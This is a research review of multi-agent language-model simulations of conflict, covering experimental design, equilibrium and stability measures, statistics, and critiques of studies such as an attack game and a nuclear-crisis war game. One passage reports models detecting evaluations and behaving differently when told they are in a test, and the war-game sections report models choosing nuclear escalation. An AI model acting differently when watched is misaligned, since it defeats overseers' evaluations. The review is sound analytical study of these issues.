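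Joint tasks give agents a reason to keep each other alive. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents form two teams, one of which must collect 150 units of wood and the other 120 of stone and 30 of gems. The group succeeds only if both teams finish and each has a survivor at turn 40. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, agents earn energy by answering exam questions and split the reward when they correctly answer the same one, so they gain by choosing different questions.

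When agents can die, a fight can bring both larger gains and larger losses. Suppose the loser of a fight in the four-agent world forfeits everything and drops out. A 30's expected gain from attacking a 20 doubles to 4.6, but if it is defeated, it also loses the 2 units it would have earned in each later round. With five or more rounds left, it does better to work than to attack. Hansen and colleagues make death reversible by letting an agent that runs out of energy return if another donates some. This gives a group-minded agent a reason to help dead agents, which it would not have if death were permanent.

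### Information, promises and time

Bhandary and colleagues ran 48 simulations in which agents saw their neighbours' holdings and 48 in which they did not. Visibility nearly tripled the number of attacks and raised the share of the biosphere remaining at the end from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent, while the average survival rate stayed at 55 per cent. They ran each combination of settings only once, but their combat rule would lead one to expect the difference in attacks. The stronger side always wins, so an agent that cannot see its neighbours' holdings has to guess which of them it can beat.

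Messages can be public or private. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, players negotiate in pairs through channels that the others cannot read, so a player can promise the same territory to two rivals. When messages are public, bystanders can compare what an agent promised with what it did. They can also learn who is likely to side with whom, which matters for forming a coalition against a leader.

No rule in that game enforces promises, and the only penalty for breaking one is how the other players react. If promises were binding, the stronger partner in an alliance could commit to sparing the weaker one, which would no longer have to fear the next fight. Much of the theory in the previous section would then no longer apply. A designer can also choose something in between, such as a fine for breaking a deal, which O'Neill and colleagues suggest for future work.

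Reputation depends on memory, because an agent with a longer record of past events can hold a betrayal against a rival for longer. Masumori and Ikegami's agents write themselves a note at every step, but the prompt includes only the last three. An agent attacked four steps ago may have no record of it unless it mentioned the attack again in a later note. Hansen and colleagues show each agent its own last ten rounds and the last five of every other agent.

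Turn order can by itself give a player an advantage. O'Neill and colleagues have players take turns but ban attacks on each player's first turn, so whoever starts cannot overrun an opponent who has not yet moved. Bhandary and colleagues shuffle the order of attacks every round. In Hansen and colleagues' world, all agents commit to an action without seeing the others' final choices, which makes coordination harder but removes the advantage of moving last.

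The effects of a known last round are familiar from the prisoner's dilemma. Hiding the last round takes care, because agents can look for hints. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* includes a warning that the word "final" in the other side's message never refers to the final round. O'Neill and colleagues' game has no fixed end and stops when one player captures two goal regions known only to that player. Players may therefore not know when an ally is dangerously close to winning.

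### Goals and players

The goal stated in a prompt can matter more than the rules of the world. Hansen and colleagues ran every version of their world five times with each of two goals. In one condition, each agent was told to "maximize your own energy", and in the other, all of them were told to maximise the group's total. The second goal removes most of the conflict of interest, so agents that donate energy to each other under it are following an instruction. Agents in both conditions were also told that staying active was their primary motivation, so neither condition can show whether a model would try to survive without being told to.

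A prompt can suggest behaviour without stating a goal. In the instructions for their game, O'Neill and colleagues call the negotiation tool "Collude" and advise players to form alliances, which makes it hard to call the alliances spontaneous. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal, but in their prompt they mention that killing another agent brings energy, list each agent's parent and descendants, and ask the agent for its "thoughts and feelings". These details encourage a model to write as a living creature would.

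The last choice is which models play. Copies of one model may all make the same decision for the same reason, which can look like a social norm. A mixed population avoids this, but differences between the models then have to be separated from other effects. *Emergence World* (2026) compares the two approaches by running some worlds on one model and others on several. Hansen and colleagues mix five models. Larger models spend more energy on each word they generate, so a difference in behavior could come from either the model or its energy needs. They therefore added a version in which every model spends the same amount of energy per word.

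### How many features to include

Real groups of agents will have most of these features, which is one reason to include them all. Lee and colleagues propose four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a society.

- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against other agents or the system. Several agents can have the same kind of goal, such as their own profit.
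- **Rules and governance.** Shared constraints settle what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes end and what happens to violators.
- **Autonomy.** The agents themselves reason and decide. Trading programs that execute fixed strategies would form a society of the firms that own them.
- **Scale and complexity.** A large population interacts over a long time and produces patterns that no individual's behaviour explains.

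Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system has all four properties. The four-agent world clearly lacks scale, and the group-goal version of Hansen and colleagues' world lacks the first property as well. Lee and colleagues want designers to study each property by turning it into adjustable settings, such as the number of actions an agent can take. They also warn that excessive complexity in a simulated society makes it harder to identify what causes the behaviour of interest.

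That warning is in tension with their fourth property. A large, long-running world resembles deployment more closely, but rerunning it for every rule that might matter is expensive. There is a good case for using small worlds to study the balance of power, because the theory makes distinct predictions for three or four agents and a designer can still work out the incentives by hand. However, small worlds cannot reveal effects that appear only in large populations.

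Results from even a small test world can mislead if its designer tries only one set of rules. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only how they traded. When a program collected all the bids and matched the best ones, the agents achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade. When it paired buyers and sellers at random and let each side make one proposal, they achieved 56.4 per cent. The models' ranking also changed. In the random pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33 per cent. In an auction with standing offers, Gemini achieved 35 per cent and Claude achieved 81 per cent.

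Even if every trader offered its true value or cost, random pairs would average about 84 per cent, because some pairings leave good trades unmade, while the matching program would achieve 100 per cent. Random pairing therefore accounts for about half of the 32-point gap. The rest depends on how the models bid under each rule.

### Control conditions

Scripted players, such as those honest traders, are the most direct way to find out what the rules produce on their own. Bhandary and colleagues ran their world with agents that followed fixed preferences for production and attack. They drew the preferences at random, gave every agent in a run the same ones, and picked out the 1 per cent of runs that best matched each language-model experiment. These runs roughly reproduced how resources and attack rates developed, although picking the closest of many random runs makes a good fit more likely.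 They did not reproduce how the language models changed their behaviour when the prompt gave them different information. Those changes are therefore better evidence of something specific to language models than the overall course of a run is. Players that choose at random would be an even simpler baseline.

Designers can test whether communication matters by removing it, but the result depends on exactly what they remove. O'Neill and colleagues silenced one player while its three rivals could still negotiate. The silenced player's win rate fell, which shows the effect of excluding one player but not how the whole group would behave in silence. Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion phase for everyone. Talking uses energy in their world, so the agents lost a means of coordination and saved energy at the same time. A cleaner control would deduct the same amount of energy for a message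 that nobody receives.

Making resources abundant tests whether conflict comes from need. In the four-agent world, a designer could raise the wage to 4, and any attacks that continued would need another explanation. The comparison works only if nothing else changes. Masumori and Ikegami observed populations of up to 60 agents in a world with food, but tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The number of agents and the distance between them therefore changed along with the food supply. So did the agents' prospects, because killing the other agent could only postpone death by about twenty steps. Pasichnyk first varied upkeep and the number of food sites together, then repeated the experiment varying only upkeep. Most settings in the repeat had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

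Neutral wording is the hardest control to achieve. Masumori and Ikegami found that agents behaved similarly when milder phrases replaced "attack and kill". But when they added one sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game, the attack rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 83 to 17 per cent in the test without food. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50 per cent. Every attack rate in that test is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per setting. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop is equally consistent with the model adapting to whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin.

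*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, suggests that such problems are common. Six language models judged whether each study's instructions steered the agents unnecessarily, and flagged 50.6 per cent of the studies. That figure is uncertain, because the share ranged from about 27 to 72 per cent depending on the judge, and agreement with human reviewers was moderate. The same models identified what a study was testing in 65 per cent of cases, and in about 84 per cent for strategic games and social dilemmas.

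One of the audit's own experiments, directly relevant to balancing, repeated a study of whether groups of three agents settle into consistent friendships and rivalries, such as two agents with a common enemy becoming friends. When the prompt listed who was whose friend or enemy, 60.7 per cent of the groups became consistent in this way, compared with 34.4 per cent when the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Hiding the labels made the theory harder to recognise, but it also gave the agents less information, so the harder task may explain some of the drop. A designer can separate the two effects by keeping all the information in the prompt and changing only the familiar vocabulary, for instance by replacing "ally" and "enemy" with a plain record of who attacked whom.

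## How to tell whether the agents have settled

When researchers write that a group of agents has stabilised, they may mean that the agents' behaviour has stopped changing, that no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium), or that the group returns to the same pattern after a shock. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### Behaviour that has stopped changing

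A researcher can compare each agent's holdings and attack rate across two late stretches of the same run, such as rounds 201 to 250 and 251 to 300 of a 300-round run. The pattern has settled if the differences are small compared with the ordinary variation between rounds. The researcher should choose the windows and the threshold beforehand, because most noisy runs contain a flat stretch somewhere.

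In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested whether each firm's output had converged. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, so restraint by each firm benefits all of them. They counted a firm's output as converged if the range from its 10th to its 90th percentile, over the last 100 of 300 periods, lay within 10 per cent of the Nash level. This test requires output to be both stable and close to the Nash level, so a firm that produced exactly 60 per cent of the Nash amount throughout those 100 periods would fail even though its output was constant. It is better to report the width of the range and its distance from the Nash level separately.

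*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) uses the rank correlation between the round number and the group's distance from equilibrium to measure whether the agents are settling. A negative correlation means they are getting closer to equilibrium. The measure is uninformative if they start at equilibrium or never reach it.

Group averages can also hide changes among individual agents. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation among language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, but the individual agents did not behave like the individual people. In a contest for resources, the largest share could stay at 40 per cent while three agents took turns holding it. The comparison therefore has to track each agent separately.

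### Whether any agent could gain

The standard measure is exploitability, which is the most an agent could increase its earnings by changing only its own strategy, averaged over all agents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition, under which exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) includes a small market that illustrates exploitability. Two agents each run a firm that earns *x*(15 − *X*), where *x* is the firm's output and *X* is the total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. In one game, the agents started there and by round five had cut output to 3.75 each. Each then earned 28.1, the most they can each earn when both produce the same amount. But if one firm stays at 3.75,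 the other can earn 31.6 by producing 5.625. An agent could therefore gain 3.5 in a single round by changing only its own output, so the agents' one-round exploitability is 3.5 and producing 3.75 each is not an equilibrium of the one-round game.

Deviating can become unprofitable over several rounds. If the other firm responds by producing 5 for the rest of the game, the deviating firm gains 3.5 once and loses 3.1 in every later round, so it loses overall if at least two rounds remain after the deviation. The agents knew when the game would end, and one of them played the exact best reply in the last round. Their restraint had settled by the middle of the game, but it was not an equilibrium of the whole game.

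In a larger world, a researcher can save the state partway through a run, replace one agent with a program that searches for the best response, and continue the run both with and without the replacement. If the program clearly gains more resources than the agent it replaced across repeated pairs of runs, the original pattern was not an equilibrium. If it does not, this is weaker evidence that the pattern was an equilibrium, because the program may have missed a better strategy.

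Deshpande and Jacobson's results illustrate the problem. When two firms run by GPT-4 competed, average prices were 10 to more than 80 per cent above the Nash level, and profits were usually higher too. Against a program that best-responded to the previous period's output, GPT-4 ended at the Nash level in all three runs. The extra profit disappeared, so the program would probably have earned less than the model it replaced. A program that planned several periods ahead might have earned more. Where nobody can calculate the best response, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent from scratch against the frozen strategy. The gain this opponent finds is a lower limit on the largest possible gain, and the many rounds of training would be expensive with language models.

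Theory suggests that such tests should usually find agents near equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and come to respond almost optimally to those beliefs. Both conditions look doubtful for some models. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read three open-weight models' estimates of an opponent's strategy from their internal activations. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the model's own estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play. The models' updating also drifted further from Bayes' rule as the game went on.

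The Nash test has a more basic problem when all the agents run on the same model. It assumes that one agent changes its strategy while the others keep theirs, but whatever leads one copy to change may lead the rest to change too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines a "similarity equilibrium", in which each agent assumes that a similar agent will copy its deviation with probability *b*. At *b* = 0 this is the Nash condition. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 each for defecting), a cooperator expects 4 − 3*b* if it defects and 3 if it keeps cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in this sense when *b* is at least one third.

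Many models behave roughly this way when told how similar the other player is. Of nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested, six went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all above that. When the agents are copies of one another, a replacement test may therefore show that an outsider could gain from the group's restraint, even though no member would abandon it.

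### Whether the pattern returns after a shock

Yao and colleagues also tested whether cooperation could recover. In round six they forced one firm to produce 5.625, and the other, run by Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised its output to 5 in response. It went back to 3.75, restoring cooperation, only after they had the first firm make a concession by cutting its output to 2.5. The prompt may partly explain this behavior. The prompt they print for a companion game includes advice to match low bids and punish exploitation, so if the Cournot prompt was similar, the agent was following instructions.

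In a contest for resources, the obvious shock is to move some units from one agent to another in a saved copy of the run. The researcher can then compare that copy with an undisturbed one. In theory, the balance may not recover fully. Suppose three agents hold 50, 25 and 25 units, which is resource-stable because one of them has exactly half, and the researcher moves 2.5 units from the largest to each of the others. Now any two can rob the third. If a threatened agent protects itself by giving the largest enough units to return it to 50, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model, the largest share recovers, but the other two agents hold 22.5 and 27.5 units instead of 25 each.

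Removing an agent shows whether that agent was restraining the largest one, and how quickly the largest agent acts once the other is gone. Removal cannot show whether the old pattern would return, because without one of the 25s, the largest agent has twice the strength of its remaining rival and can take everything.

### Measuring dominance

Four measures of concentration are common. The simplest is the share held by the richest agent. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents hold equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group owns everything. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares. Its inverse, the effective number of actors, is the number of equal actors that would give the same index.

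| Measure | Shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Shares 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.375 | 0.345 |
| Effective number of actors | 2.67 | 2.90 |

The first division is more concentrated on every measure, yet it is the resource-stable one. Low concentration is therefore not proof of stability.

These measures also change smoothly where the theory has a sharp boundary. If the largest agent's share rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and the other two lose equal amounts, the effective number of actors falls only from 2.67 to 2.63, but the largest agent can now defeat the other two together. Researchers should state whether any agent holds more than half, and they should measure strength instead of wealth wherever the contest rule distinguishes them. They should also state whether they count dead agents. If two survivors hold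 half each, the Gini coefficient is 0 when the dead third agent is excluded and 0.33 when it is included. *Emergence World*, covered in a later section, uses a broader set of indicators.

### Measuring coalitions

A coalition's duration is the number of rounds for which its members keep helping or sparing each other. Turnover is the share of allied pairs in one window that have split by the next. Researchers should measure both from actions, because agents can keep promising friendship after they have started attacking. Frequent switching maintains the balance of power if agents change sides whenever someone new takes the lead, so high turnover is not necessarily a sign of disorder. A permanent alliance of two against one can amount to joint dominance.

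If agents are balancing against the leader, they should attack it more often than chance would predict. In a group of four, the three non-leaders would direct a third of their attacks at the leader if they chose targets at random. If they make 60 attacks, the expected number on the leader is 20, and 30 or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, provided the choices are independent.

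That baseline is still too simple for a world with a map, where a leader with more territory has more neighbours. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues divide the number of attacks by the number of opportunities, counting an opportunity whenever another agent stands in a neighbouring cell. The same approach would work for attacks on a leader. The size of an effect also matters. When they told GPT-4o-mini agents that a difference in an inherited marker made aggression more likely, the marker had a statistically detectable effect but explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in attack decisions.

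Agents may also attack the leader simply because it has the most resources to take. Attacks on the leader are better evidence of balancing when the attackers would have gained more by robbing a weaker agent.

### How many observations there are

Suppose that 13 of 20 games end in war. The observed rate is 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for proportions, runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. With 65 wars in 100 games, the interval narrows to about 55 to 74 per cent. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses this interval with 100 games for each version of its rules, more than most studies of conflict can run.

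Pooling models makes a sample larger but can produce an average that fits none of them. In Chupilkin's basic attack game, the rate of war was also 65 per cent, from 80 games. His figures imply that the four models went to war in 19, 18, 15 and 0 of their 20 games each. The count of 0, for Claude Sonnet, is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

Counting agents instead of runs exaggerates the evidence further. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one model private briefs about a budget and let some of them talk for 30 rounds. Afterwards, answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more among the copies that talked than among the others. Writing alone for the same number of calls produced about three-quarters of that extra shift, so much of it may come from producing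 text rather than from interaction. Runs are still the better unit to count, because agents in the same run respond to one another. Treating eight agents as eight observations overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

If each run counts once, three runs per condition are too few for a permutation test to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs per condition, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.03. Runs with the same setup can also differ widely, as they did in CoordX World, which a later section covers.

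Copies of the same model behave alike even before they interact. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so all ten together were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing two models raised that number to about 2.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are also correlated, more so among larger models and those from the same company, so a mixed population is not fully independent.

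Neither result comes from a conflict game, but they matter for coalitions because three copies of a model that see the same leader may all attack it without coordinating. To check, a researcher can show each copy the same situation separately, with no messages between them, and count how often they choose the same target.

### Wording, recall and suspicion

Chupilkin did not vary his prompts, arguing that there is no defined population of prompts to sample from and that a fairer standard is whether results hold across models within one design. This is reasonable for rewordings that change the game, but some changes to a prompt leave the game unchanged. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma whose actions were named Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs differed. When the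 actions were renamed Circle and Square, the same models mixed the two. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation shifted significantly when the same payoffs were framed in terms of morality or risk, and when the agents' memory was formatted differently.

Framing can determine whether a model takes part at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch in a scenario where two nations compete for a resource. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game.

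Sensitivity to labels suggests that models respond partly to games they have memorized. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates memory from calculation with four versions of each game: the standard one, one with a new story and new labels, one that also changes the numbers, and one that changes which move has the highest payoff. In the last version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is always the better choice, so a model that defects is repeating the usual move from the familiar game instead of responding to the payoffs. The paper also tests, outside the game, whether the model can name the game.

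Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each closed-source developer did best in its family. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

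The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested act much as they otherwise would. In survival games, however, GPT-4o attacked less when Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was in a game, which is direct evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour. A world of agents fighting over energy units is easy to recognise as artificial, so it seems sensible to tell the agents this in one version and not in another, and to treat the difference as part of the result.

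### Reading the agents' reasons

An agent's private reasoning may not be what caused its action, even if the agent writes that it attacked the leader to stop it from winning. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' internal estimates were usually more accurate than the ones they stated. Altering the internal estimates moved the models' choices in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of trials in simple matrix games, where chance would give 50. Those models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Their choices changed much more when the researchers wrote the estimates into the prompt, so reasoning written before an action may well influence it. A researcher can test this by deleting, say, the mention of the leader from the reasoning and checking whether the agent still attacks.

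Researchers may also be tempted to have another language model read long logs. Kundu and colleagues had a Gemini model check each piece of reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Such judges have biases. In Li and colleagues' study, the identity of the model that had written a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in judges' scores, and questions that worked well with one judge could do little better than guessing with another. In a mixed population, researchers could mistake this bias for a difference in the agents' motives. Coding a sample by hand and using judges from different developers would expose some of it, and attacks and transfers can be measured without a judge.

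### Old models

Most published studies used models at least a generation older than the strongest public models of December 2026. Deshpande and Jacobson's main results come from GPT-4, and Moroni and colleagues' from GPT-4o-mini. Versions can also change within a study. Zheng and colleagues ran the two conditions of their DeepSeek comparison under different model names and did not record the exact revisions.

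In these games, newer models differ from older ones in behavior as well as capability. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with no information about similarity, GPT-4o cooperated in some games and defected in others, while the eight newer models defected almost every time.

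## Experiments where agents choose between attack and restraint

The simplest test of restraint is Chupilkin's game, in which agents either attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. He ran four versions of it, each 20 times with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and Claude Sonnet), for a total of 320 games. All the agents in a game ran on the same model. In the basic version, two agents play without knowing how long the game will last. Each of the other versions changes one thing: a third agent joins, the prompt specifies exactly ten rounds, or the agents can post public messages.

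| Version | Games ending in war | Wars starting in round one | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, two agents | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 49% |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 62% |
| Ten rounds announced | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 83% |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 26% |

Chupilkin concludes that the models respond to incentives largely as theories of international relations predict. War is more common when there are more actors or when the end is known in advance, and less common when the models can communicate. No model showed the opposite pattern. The explanations for these trends are less certain, because so much happens at the first move.

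In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in round one. Of the 29 pairs that got past that round, 28 kept the peace for all ten rounds. An agent making its first move has seen nothing of the other agent. The 65 per cent war rate therefore measures how four models answer one prompt, and is weak evidence of what a pair of agents converges on. In 25 of the wars, one copy of the model attacked and the other did nothing, so the two had not reached a common understanding.

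### What a third agent changes

Political scientists have long argued over whether a world of several powers is more dangerous than a world of two. The rise in the war rate from 65 to 81.3 per cent does not by itself show that it is. One attack is enough to start a war, so adding a player raises the rate even if nobody behaves differently.

If two agents choose independently and 35 per cent of pairs stay peaceful, each agent holds back with probability √0.35, or 0.59. Three such agents all hold back with probability 0.59³, or 0.21, so war would break out in about 79 per cent of games, which accounts for almost all of the observed effect.

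This calculation treats the four models as one average model, but they differ greatly, so the next table repeats it for each model separately.

| Model | War with two agents | Expected with three, if behaviour is unchanged | Observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

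GPT-5 and Gemini were already near the maximum and Sonnet was at zero, so a third copy of any of them adds little. By this estimate, arithmetic accounts for about 6 of the 16 points, and a change in behaviour accounts for the other 10.

In the basic version, Chupilkin counted 25 wars with one attacker and 27 with two. If copies of each model choose independently at that model's own rate, there should be about 26 of each. A single average model would have produced 39 and 13, so the calculation with separate rates is more reliable. The share of individual agents that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent to 62 per cent in the three-agent games, and adding players does not by itself raise that share.

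Most of the unexplained rise comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars in 20 games to six. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Sonnet's wars were probably the six three-agent wars that began after round one, since the other 59 began in round one and the other three models had 59 wars in total. Two of the six later wars began in round ten. In its log, Sonnet called that round a "natural focal point" for attacking, although its prompt gave the number of rounds as unknown.

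An agent has good reason to worry more about being attacked in a larger group. If it thinks each neighbour has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, its estimated risk of being attacked is 10 per cent with one neighbour and 19 per cent with two. Consistent with this, the share of entries in Chupilkin's logs that expressed explicit worry about being struck first rose from 28 to 34 per cent in the larger group.

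These results are not evidence about the balance of power, because an attack in this game has no target and ends the game for everyone. Agents therefore cannot join forces against another agent or come to its defence.

### A last round that everyone knows about

Telling agents there would be ten rounds produced 28 more wars than the basic version. Only nine of the additional wars were in the first round, and the other 19 came later. Chupilkin suggests that knowing when the game would end led agents to start wars earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the basic version, which had almost no late wars that could have moved earlier.

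A split between models fits the counts better. GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini played 60 of these games in total, and 60 wars began in round one. The 20 later wars match Sonnet's 20 games. If this reading is right, three models attacked at once, as the textbook argument predicts, while Sonnet kept the peace for nearly seven rounds on average and then attacked before the end, much as people do. The 100 per cent figure for war under a deadline would then combine two different patterns of behaviour.

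### Messages that nobody had read yet

Public messages cut the war rate to 42.5 per cent. The rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 30 for GPT-5 Mini, but only from 95 to 90 for GPT-5. Chupilkin attributes the effect to what the agents wrote. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised to do nothing and asked for the same in return. One GPT-5 agent proposed that any agent planning to end the peace announce it a round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise strike.

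The timing does not fit that explanation. Agents post a message together with their move, and the other side sees it only from the next round on, so the public log was empty when agents made their first choice. Yet nearly all the improvement came in the first round, where wars fell from 51 to 33. Each version had only one war after that, so there were almost no wars left that reading messages could have prevented.

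The prompt's description of the channel must have changed the first move. Agents may have thought peace was worth preserving because they expected that talking later would make it easier to keep. Or the mention of communication may have made the game seem to be about cooperation. Telling agents they will have a channel but then delivering no messages would isolate the effect of the description. Having agents exchange messages before the first move, as in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, described earlier, would test the effect of talking.

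Of the 34 wars that still occurred when agents could communicate, 27 were one-sided, and Chupilkin infers that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But attacks coincide less often anyway when they are rarer. If agents chose independently, each model's war rate would imply about 22 one-sided wars, and the difference between 22 and 27 could be chance.

Chupilkin sorted the private logs by recurring phrases and found that in about half the entries from the basic version, agents reasoned about cooperating when they didn't know how many rounds the game would last. But each agent writes an entry every round, so a ten-round game produces 20 entries and a first-round war produces two. The 28 peaceful games produced about 84 per cent of all the entries, and Sonnet alone wrote 60 per cent, so the breakdown largely describes how Sonnet reasons.

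### A nuclear crisis with a scoreboard

When agents can choose how far to escalate, restraint is a matter of degree. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

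Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 described options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear options carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would escalate the action, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

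In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side made a move at or above the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Two of the higher options only threaten a strategic strike, so the figure may overstate actual use. Counting by game also makes such moves look more common than they were. Of roughly 600 decisions that were followed by another turn, Payne lists 28 as moves of this kind. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2.

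The finding most relevant to restraint is that no model ever made a concession to its opponent, even when losing badly. Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne calls this result puzzling and somewhat alarming, and wonders whether training lets models learn to escalate but not to capitulate.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for why the models did not concede. After each turn, territory moves to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. Conceding therefore loses territory even to an opponent who stands still, and its only benefit is less wear on the armed forces. A simple program that maximised territory would not have conceded either. Several scenarios also include a warning that a leader who backs down will lose allies or invite further challenges.

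The result also depends on Payne treating the option "Return to Start Line" as the status quo. The option is described as all forces returning to their positions before the crisis, which many people would call a withdrawal. The models chose it 45 times, about 7 per cent of their moves.

Opponents seldom de-escalated after a threat. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 77 (27 per cent) were followed by a less escalatory move from the opponent on the next turn. In the other 73 per cent, the opponent either escalated or stayed at the same level. Payne's abstract says that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but this can't be checked against the 73 per cent figure because it combines both outcomes. Payne also gives no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat, so threats could have made de-escalation more or less likely. GPT-5.2 made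 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, which its opponents noticed.

Time limits had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its matches against other models in the nine games without a deadline, but won six of eight in the twelve games with one. On Payne's scale, where 100 is the highest level of conventional war and 1,000 is nuclear war, its average position rose from 78 to 200. Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed. In one game that GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon.

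Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the effects of time pressure and story can't be fully separated. One of these games involved an imminent first strike, and another the destruction of the regime. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the scenario about mining rights, where survival was not at stake and the side ahead at turn 15 took everything. This suggests that the deadline, or at least a deadline combined with a winner-take-all prize, led to the escalation.

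Knowing when the game would end led three models to attack at the start in Chupilkin's game, whereas half of the deadline games in Payne's ended within two turns of the limit. The difference makes sense given the rules. An attack ends Chupilkin's game, so a side that waits risks being attacked first. In Payne's game, a side can lose ground and win it back, and it becomes desperate only when the turns are running out.

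One game did produce something like a lasting balance. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns and Gemini's in nine. These differences may not come from the models, because each played itself only once and the three games used different scenarios. Payne also uses the Claude game to argue that mutual credibility can speed up a war, but a single game is weak evidence for that claim.

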